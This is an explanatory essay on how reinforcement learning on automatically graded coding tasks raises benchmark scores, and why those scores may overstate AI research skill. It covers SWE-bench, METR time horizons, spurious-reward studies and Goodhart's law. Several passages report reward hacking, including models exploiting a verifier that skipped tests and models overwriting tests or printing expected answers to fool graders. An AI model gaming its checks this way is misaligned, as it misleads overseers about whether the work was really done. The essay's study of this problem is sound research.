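# Reinforcement Learning on Gradeable Coding Tasks and the Gap Between Benchmark Scores and Research Skill

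## Coding tasks that can be graded automatically, and what their scores are used for

AI companies improve their language models partly by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model attempts a programming problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. A task is *verifiable* if a program can check its result, most often by running the code against tests. An *open-ended* task has no automatic check, so people have to judge the result or wait, sometimes for years, to find out whether it was any good.

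Verifiable coding tasks also measure models' abilities, and forecasters use the scores to estimate how soon AI will be able to do AI research. The estimate matters because AI that could do a researcher's whole job might greatly speed up AI development. But the scores come mostly from well-defined tasks, and much of research is open-ended.

### How a program grades a coding task

SWE-bench, a popular benchmark for repairing real software, shows how the grading works. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its code, and a list of issues, where users report bugs or ask for new features. To fix an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

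Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The condition about tests matters most, because someone who fixes a bug often adds a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and that test can also grade anyone else's fix. The team then ran the tests before and after applying the human fix, and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the human fix, since other solvers would have no way to know its name. This left 2,294 tasks.

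The model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the repository as it stood before the fix, typically thousands of files. It does not see the tests. Its job is to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. They check that the patch cures the reported problem.
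- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed all along and must go on passing. They check that the patch has broken nothing else.

Suppose a calendar library crashes on 29 February. A fail-to-pass test checks that date, and pass-to-pass tests check everything the library could already do. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests of existing behaviour. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The patch need not resemble the human one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a later subset of 500 tasks that people have checked by hand.

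Automated tests grade a patch without anyone reading it. This saves labour but limits what the grade can establish, because tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The evaluation nonprofit METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass.

More recently, METR set the task of designing a new evaluation for AI systems. METR's researchers had to score the proposals themselves and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is hard to see what automated test could have replaced the researchers, because an evaluation can run without errors and return a number without measuring anything useful.

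Plenty of research work can be only partly graded by a program. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), one of the eight researchers interviewed described a case where a model scores 75% on some measure, the team needs 80%, and an agent has to work out how to get there. A program can check whether the model reaches 80%, but not whether the improvement will carry over to a much larger model or whether the score was worth raising.

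### Benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model completes. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. Scores like this rank models reasonably well but are a poor measure of how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a proper unit, so a small increase in score may reflect a very large increase in ability, or the reverse. Scores also depend on how much the tester is willing to spend. Many software benchmarks cap the cost of a model's work at around $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By contrast, a single run at one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Once a model solves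 nearly every task in a benchmark, its score has almost no room to rise, and scores on the next benchmark start from a different zero point.

METR devised the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, all scored automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The goal of one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster.

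The next step is to time people. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is two hours, where the ordinary average would be two and a half.) Then the model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

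$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the model's record of successes and failures. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon should therefore succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric in the logarithm of time, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

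The horizons in the 2025 paper doubled about every seven months when plotted against release dates. Newsroom America reported that METR updated the plot in November 2026, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer and some that were more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

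These figures are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people who are new to the code, not experienced employees. When METR gave contractors some of its own repair jobs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The model itself usually takes several times less time than a person would. The 50% is also an average over tasks that differ a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

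The curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. They found that difficulty rose very little across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

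The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so forecasters can rely more on the doubling time than on the horizons.

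The time horizon expresses coding scores in better units, but the scores still don't measure research skill. The task suite behind the original trend consists of self-contained problems with clear success criteria that can be checked automatically.

### What research skill consists of

*Research skill* here means the abilities needed to produce new findings: choosing questions, designing experiments, building them, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. The most detailed attempt to break this work into tasks is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. It is named after a US government database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 occupations, whose entries are far too broad for this purpose. Denain, Kwon and Ho list over sixty tasks done at leading AI companies and rate AI's contribution to each from 0 (AI adds nothing)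 to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). A 3 means AI does large chunks under close human direction. They acknowledge that the ratings are quite subjective.

Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the tasks into six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch's ratings cover how much of this work AI does today, but not whether a program could grade it. The table gives a rough answer to that second question for each category, with examples.

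| Category | Examples of the work | Can a program grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing a question; deciding whether to scale up a training method | Hardly. The result comes late, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out |
| Design | Planning an experiment and its comparisons | In part. A program can check that a plan fits the budget, but not that it would settle the question |
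| Build | Writing, debugging and speeding up experiment code | Mostly, with tests and timings |
| Run | Watching training runs; keeping computer clusters and deployed models working | Largely, where the aim is uptime, speed or recovery from a known fault |
| Analyze | Working out what a result means | Only where somebody already knows the answer |
| Communicate | Writing a memo of the main findings | Hardly. A program can check figures and format, but readers judge the rest |

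Coding benchmarks mostly test the Build row, and they don't cover quite all of it. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that the bugs most worth fixing raise no error. The code runs but gives mathematically wrong results, so there is no failing test to start from. Another asked what to conclude when an agent tries a new model architecture and reports that it failed, since the idea may be bad or the agent may have made a coding mistake. Such a mistake also spoils the analysis, so reliable coding matters more to research than the Build row alone suggests.

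### Why forecasters use coding scores anyway

Coding scores are relatively quick to produce. A full METR evaluation involves around 1,000 runs, which would take about a day without breakdowns but in practice takes a week or two, including checks for cheating. Having experts read and debate research proposals from every new model would take much more work. New coding scores also appear often enough to reveal forecasting errors quickly. METR added newly measured models in seven of the ten months from August 2025 to May 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR employee, revisits predictions for 2026 that the employee published in mid-January and by the next month thought were much too conservative about software. Time horizons also allow comparison over years, from the models of 2019, which could manage only tasks of a few seconds, to the present.

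Few other series offer all this, so forecasters have relied on METR's measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *AI 2027* extended the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a step toward automating research.

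Coding makes up a large part of AI research, which is a better reason than convenience for using coding tasks. All eight of Owen's interviewees stressed how much time engineering and debugging took, even for senior people, while coming up with hypotheses was vital but quick. Six thought that an AI able to pass the evaluation tasks he showed them, such as building a well-defined experiment, would automate a substantial share of their hours. Their estimates varied widely even for the same example task, with one saying 60% of their time and another saying hours or days in a project of several months.

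Eight interviews from 2024 cannot establish what share of a project's time goes to coding, but whatever the share is, it limits how much AI coding can speed up the project. If coding takes 60% of the time and AI reduces that to zero, the project runs two and a half times as fast. Better coding cannot speed it up further, because the remaining 40% is other work, most of it in the rows of the table that a program grades badly. Epoch calls the general danger of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting."

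### What training on the tasks might do to the scores

The *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between an indirect measure and the thing it stands for once somebody optimises the measure. Coding scores are especially exposed to it because the grader that scores a model can also be used to train it. SWE-bench was released with a training set of 19,000 tasks, collected by much the same procedure from 37 other projects. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models do not train on them. This protects the answers, but it cannot stop a company from training on thousands of similar tasks, and a company that wants its model to write better code has good reason to do so.

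A forecaster who uses a coding score to estimate research ability makes two inferences, first from the score to general coding ability, and then from coding ability to the rest of research. Leaked answers and exploited tests weaken the first inference. Training that builds real skill at only one kind of task can weaken either inference, depending on how narrow the skill is. Both inferences may also be reliable. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use, none of which sounds specific to code. Does training on verifiable coding tasks make the scores a worse guide to the parts of research that no program can grade, and if so, by how much?

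## How reinforcement learning turns test results into higher scores

Researchers call training on verifiable tasks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). AI companies keep most details of their training private, but *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes one run step by step. All three authors work at Surge AI, which sells training tasks, so they have an interest in the result. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,700 coding tasks.

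### One training step

Each task comes in an *environment*, a package containing a workspace, an instruction and a *verifier*, which is the tests or program that grade an attempt. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model has to change a real repository, and hidden tests grade the change, much as in SWE-bench. In the other 700, it has to produce something at the command line, and hidden checks inspect the result.

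1. The algorithm draws 16 tasks.
2. The model makes eight complete attempts, or *rollouts*, at each task. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in an isolated copy of the workspace. The eight rollouts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
3. When a rollout ends, the verifier runs its checks, which yield a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same task.
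5. It then adjusts the model so that rollouts like the better ones become more likely and rollouts like the worse ones less likely.

The full run took 108 of these steps, about one pass through the tasks. Mehta and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests of existing behaviour pass}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

where $N$ is the number of checks on the requested behaviour and $F_j$ is the result of check $j$, from 0 for a failure to 1 for a pass. The first factor is 1 if the rollout has broken nothing and 0 otherwise. A rollout that meets 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks a single old test scores 0. Without the first factor, a model could earn more by breaking an old feature whenever that helped it satisfy two new checks.

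The comparison in step 4 turns each reward $R_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose eight rollouts on the 12-check task score 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The complete solution therefore gets an advantage of about +2.0, while rollouts that scored 0.5 get +0.4, those that scored 0.25 get −0.4, and those that scored 0 get −1.2. Training would reinforce a rollout that scored 0.5 in this group, but discourage one with the same score in a group that averaged 0.7.

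For the last step, the algorithm maximises the average over all rollouts of

$$\min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\ 1-\varepsilon_1,\ 1+\varepsilon_2)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ measures how much more likely the adjusted model is to produce rollout $i$ than the model that produced it, scaled for the rollout's length. If the advantage is positive, raising $s_i$ increases the expression only until $s_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon_2$. This limit keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much.

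Everything the model writes in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model spends an hour on a wrong theory before finding the fix, training reinforces the wrong theory along with the fix. This effect averages out only over many rollouts, because wrong theories appear more often in the failed ones.

### Why hard tasks teach little under pass/fail grading

If a training reward gave no partial credit, like SWE-bench's grader, the group comparison would often have nothing to compare. When all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all eight pass. If each rollout succeeds with probability $q$, a group of $G$ rollouts is uninformative with probability

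$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

With eight rollouts per group and a 10% success rate, every rollout fails in 43% of groups, and under pass/fail grading the model learns nothing from those groups. At a 5% success rate the share is 66%, so the model most often gets no training signal on the tasks where it has the most left to learn. Partial credit helps because the algorithm can still rank eight failures by how many checks each one met.

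Another remedy is to run more rollouts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build environments, for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. Several wanted tasks that the model already passes 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight would be uninformative, compared with 27% of groups of 64, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much computing. One person suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore stop being useful as the model improves, and a company that wants to continue training needs a supply of harder ones.

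### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on the checks that run when the rollout ends. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. A reward based on those tests does not favour the better ones. The command-line tasks in Mehta and colleagues' run had no tests of existing behaviour, so damage elsewhere on the machine lowered the reward only if one of the checks happened to cover it.

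Requirements checked by more tests also count for more in the reward. In one evaluation task with 20 requirements, the untrained model put two functions in the wrong place. This mistake violated one requirement but caused 16 of 137 tests to fail, so the attempt would have scored 0.88 under the training reward. Missing a requirement checked by a single test would have lowered the score by less than 0.01, however important the requirement was.

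Verifiers can also be wrong. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026), an audit of the study's own code scorer found that it had never run the tests for two sets of problems, so untested programs got credit. Fetanat discarded the models trained on that scorer's rewards. A model can learn to exploit such faults, which is one form of *reward hacking*, where a model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

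Nothing that happens after the rollout affects the reward. The reward therefore doesn't reflect whether the next programmer can maintain the code, or most of what makes a research decision good or bad, because these show up only later.

The reward can still encourage behaviour that isn't directly tested. Since the tests are hidden, a model that tests its own work thoroughly will catch more of its mistakes and get a higher reward. On one task that required a decompressor, with no existing program to compare it against, the trained model first wrote a compressor to generate test data. This habit would also be useful to a researcher. But Mehta and colleagues took their examples from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterward, so the examples don't show how common the habit is.

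### Does RLVR add ability or only reliability?

Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Both sides use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

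Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k for a large $k$ measures how many it can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

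Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and the range of solvable problems often shrank as training went on. They concluded that the base model set the limit on what RLVR could achieve, and found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, could go past that limit.

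Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that lucky guesses inflate pass@k in mathematics. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and people checked some cases by hand. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on a set made up largely of physics problems, probably because its training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

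Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, because code has to run and pass tests. Wen and colleagues compared a small model before and after RLVR on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and found clear pass@k gains on most of them. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so these gains came on top of distillation. With a second trained model, the difference remained at large $k$ only on medium and hard problems, so an easy benchmark could have hidden the gain.

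The programming result is more relevant here, and it counts against the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues' result still describes many training runs. Whether a run extends the model's range seems to depend on how long it lasts, what tasks it uses and how the algorithm treats rare successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for one such variation. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Mehta and colleagues' much larger model improved on all six outside benchmarks, but they report only pass@1, which cannot show whether training extended the model's range.

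Greater reliability would be valuable even if RLVR added nothing else. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the success. A verifier can do that on a verifiable task, but a person would have to read all 1,000 attempts on an open-ended one. But a model trained to repeat what usually works may try fewer unusual approaches, which is a worry for research.

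### Three ways to overstate the gain

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that RLVR works on verifiable tasks but argue that published results often exaggerate how much it improves reasoning. They identify three confounds.

The most basic source of false gains is an unequal number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. A paper that allows the trained model eight attempts and the base model one could therefore report a gain of 47 points even if training had no effect. Differences in prompts, sampling settings and versions of the test also change scores. When Tu and colleagues re-evaluated seven published models under one standard procedure, the published score was higher in 8 of 14 comparisons and lower in the other six.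 The largest drop was from 46.7% to 30.9%, on the 2024 AIME. Because these are scores of trained models and not gains over base models, they show how much the procedure matters but not how much of a typical gain is false. On a test as small as the AIME, random variation and sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points.

The second confound is that trained models leave fewer questions unanswered. A pass/fail reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the reward. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On questions that both attempted, accuracy was about the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give the trained model a higher score even though its knowledge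 hadn't improved. Training on written examples of reasoning reduced abstentions almost as much, so the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Real improvement can also occur alongside it. DeepSeek-R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, but it was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%.

The third is *contamination*, the presence of benchmark problems or their answers in a model's training data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, but none of the 2025 AIME. The AIME is also harder, which would widen the gap even without memorisation. But a model is unlikely to answer so many partly shown problems correctly unless it had been trained on many of them. RLVR can then raise the score by making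 the model better at recalling answers.

Researchers found all three problems mainly in mathematics and question answering. Tu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to agents that use tools, and companies now train and test coding models as such agents.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the same training loop with different rewards. One version rewarded correct answers, while others rewarded incorrect answers or something unrelated to correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

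| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out habits the model already had. Before training, it wrote out its reasoning as Python code on 65% of problems, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those right, and 28.0% of the rest. After training, it wrote code on more than 90% of problems, even with spurious rewards. This shift towards code explains only part of the gain, and the rest remains unexplained. If the model had written code on every problem with the same accuracy, its score would have risen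 to 60.9%, which is about half the gain that random rewards produced.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Spurious rewards rarely helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The effect was also smaller on new problems. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

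A large gain after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless researchers also test a meaningless reward or use several families of models. Much of the open research relied on Qwen models alone. Mehta and colleagues used a different family, but they trained just one model, with only the real reward. Random rewards may not help as much on long coding tasks, where a model has to satisfy dozens of hidden tests.

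### Why companies buy coding tasks

RLVR needs a verifier, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this a fundamental constraint that limits the method to areas such as mathematics and competitive programming. Software projects often come with tests. Barber and Denain's sources say that setting up a repository is also relatively cheap, whereas a working copy of a website costs around $20,000 and a good replica of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Mathematics is even easier to grade, but one founder told them it transfers less well to other skills.

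Coding also brings in money. Xu Chao (2026), in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts coding at more than 70% of leading labs' revenue from API access to their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-offering prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. Much of that work is programming, which gives Anthropic, at least, a further motive to improve its models' coding.

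Prices are better documented than total spending. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. At the usual prices, a set of 1,700 tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. According to Xu, high-quality software-engineering tasks had reached five-figure prices by July 2026.

Estimates of total spending differ widely, partly because they count different things. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected three- to fivefold growth into 2026. The SemiAnalysis discussion put the labs' 2026 budgets for data of all kinds at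 more than $10 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs pay US data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, also without a separate figure for environments. The market is large and growing quickly, but no public figure shows how much of the money goes to coding tasks.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even the largest of the Anthropic figures, a billion dollars a year on environments, would be about 2.5% of spending at that rate. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, more than most tasks cost to buy, so a company that saves money on a badly made task may waste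 more on computing than it saves. Their interviewees said the main bottleneck was keeping quality high while producing more tasks, and that finding experts to write tasks was easier than checking the experts' work.

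## How a score and the ability behind it can grow at different rates

Companies train models on tasks much like those in coding benchmarks, so a higher score may reflect ability that helps with many kinds of work, or skill that helps with little besides the benchmark. Simple algebra shows when the narrower skill grows faster than the broader ability.

### A score gain in two parts

Write a language model's score on a coding benchmark as

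$$S = \lambda A + T$$

Here $A$ is broad ability, which helps with coding and research alike, and $\lambda$ is the number of points that one unit of it adds to the score. $T$ is the target-specific part. It covers everything that raises this score without helping on different tasks, such as leaked answers, tricks that fool the tests and skills that work on only one kind of problem. The gain from one model to the next is then

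$$\Delta S = \lambda\,\Delta A + \Delta T$$

A forecaster sees only $\Delta S$.

Suppose a company spends a fraction $x$ of its training effort on verifiable coding tasks and the rest on everything else. A unit of coding training adds $b$ points through broad ability and $c$ points through target-specific skill. A unit of other training adds $d$ points, all through broad ability. The target-specific part grows faster than the broad part when $cx > bx + d(1-x)$, which means

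$$x > \frac{d}{c-b+d} \qquad \text{if } c > b$$

If $c$ is no larger than $b$, the target-specific part never grows faster, however much coding training the company does.

With the invented values $b=1$, $c=3$ and $d=2$, the threshold is one half. A company that spends a quarter of its effort on coding tasks gains 2.5 points per unit of effort, 30% of them target-specific. If it raises that share to three-quarters, it gains 3.5 points per unit, 64% of them target-specific. Its benchmark score rises faster, but the gain from broad ability drops from 1.75 points to 1.25. In reality, $b$, $c$ and $d$ would change during training, and total effort has been growing, so broad ability could still be rising faster than before even as its share of the gain fell.

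Psychologists have long used factor analysis to split human test scores in a similar way. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) traces the method to Charles Spearman's 1904 work and applies it to language models. *AI Cartography* (2026) presents a version very close to the equation above, in which each test item depends on one general factor and one factor specific to its benchmark. That version requires the two factors to be uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* describes as unlikely for real capabilities.

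Factor analyses of benchmark scores tend to find a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. That figure describes differences among many models, not what one company's latest training added, so it doesn't show that 75% of a recent coding gain is broad. And if every company buys similar training tasks, target-specific skills will rise together across models, and they will appear in the analysis as general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that an index built from many benchmarks will probably predict new benchmarks less well if it leaves in what is peculiar to each one.

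### Why effort moves to what is measured

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI because they both measure models and govern what the field works on. Decades earlier, economists studied how measurement affects what human workers focus on. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when the employer can measure only some parts of the job.

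Their main example was a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which the school can test, and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which it cannot. The effort costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$ and brings the school a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$. If the test is exact, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of tested performance is

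$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each part. The fraction comes from the curvature of the cost function, and it equals the amount of untested teaching that the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested teaching. If the teacher drops half a unit, and untested teaching is worth twice as much at the margin, the best bonus is zero. The school should pay a flat salary even though it has a perfect test of basic skills. (This assumes that teachers do some of the untested teaching without a bonus.)

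The result reverses when work on either kind of teaching makes the other easier, so that $C_{12}$ is negative. The school should then pay a larger bonus than basic skills alone would justify.

A second example is closer to research. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much attention the builder gives to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the builder can shift attention freely between punctuality and detail, any bonus for punctuality makes the builder neglect detail entirely, so the homeowner should not offer one. Similarly, working code for an experiment is worth little if the experiment cannot answer its question.

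*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI, with the AI system in the worker's place. The theory also fits the company that trains the system. Coding competes with other abilities for computing time, but the skills may also support each other, because a model that has learned to debug patiently may run better experiments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work doesn't settle which effect is larger for AI. In the two-part model, the answer depends on how $b$, the broad ability that coding training adds, compares with $c$ and $d$.

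Effort can also go into raising a score directly, without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to the statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. Contamination has the same effect on a benchmark, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the Goodhart effect, named after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about statistics used for control. Training on verifiers can produce all four, though to very different degrees.

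In the *regressional* kind, choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a coding model. Their true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does the luck in their test scores. The top scorer will lead the average by about 5.3 points, and about half of that lead will disappear on a retest with new problems. The same thing happens on a small scale in training when an unreliable test passes a wrong program and the algorithm reinforces it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. It is fairly harmless to a trend, though, because each new model's luck is independent of the last one's.

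*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the gauge can handle. In coding, a person who could repair hundreds of unfamiliar repositories would almost certainly have good judgement about software design, but a model may reach the same score in another way, without that judgement. Training on verifiers pushes scores into a range where nobody has checked the relationship between score and judgement.

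The *causal* kind matters most to forecasters. Coding scores and research skill probably rose together in earlier models partly because larger models and better data improved both. A company that trains directly on coding tasks can raise the coding score without a larger model or better data. A forecaster relying on the earlier pattern would then predict an improvement in research skill that hasn't happened. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simpler example. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but a model trained to write at length will produce longer answers that are no better. Training on verifiers causes this kind of failure whenever $\Delta T$ is above zero.

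*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A coding model does much the same when it overwrites the tests, or recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. It doesn't need a hostile goal beforehand, because training rewards any attempt that fools the grader. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this kind of failure aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for it. METR's evaluations now include checks for cheating.

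*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that regressional Goodhart isn't what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one here because a retest removes luck but not a skill that works only on the benchmark's kind of task.

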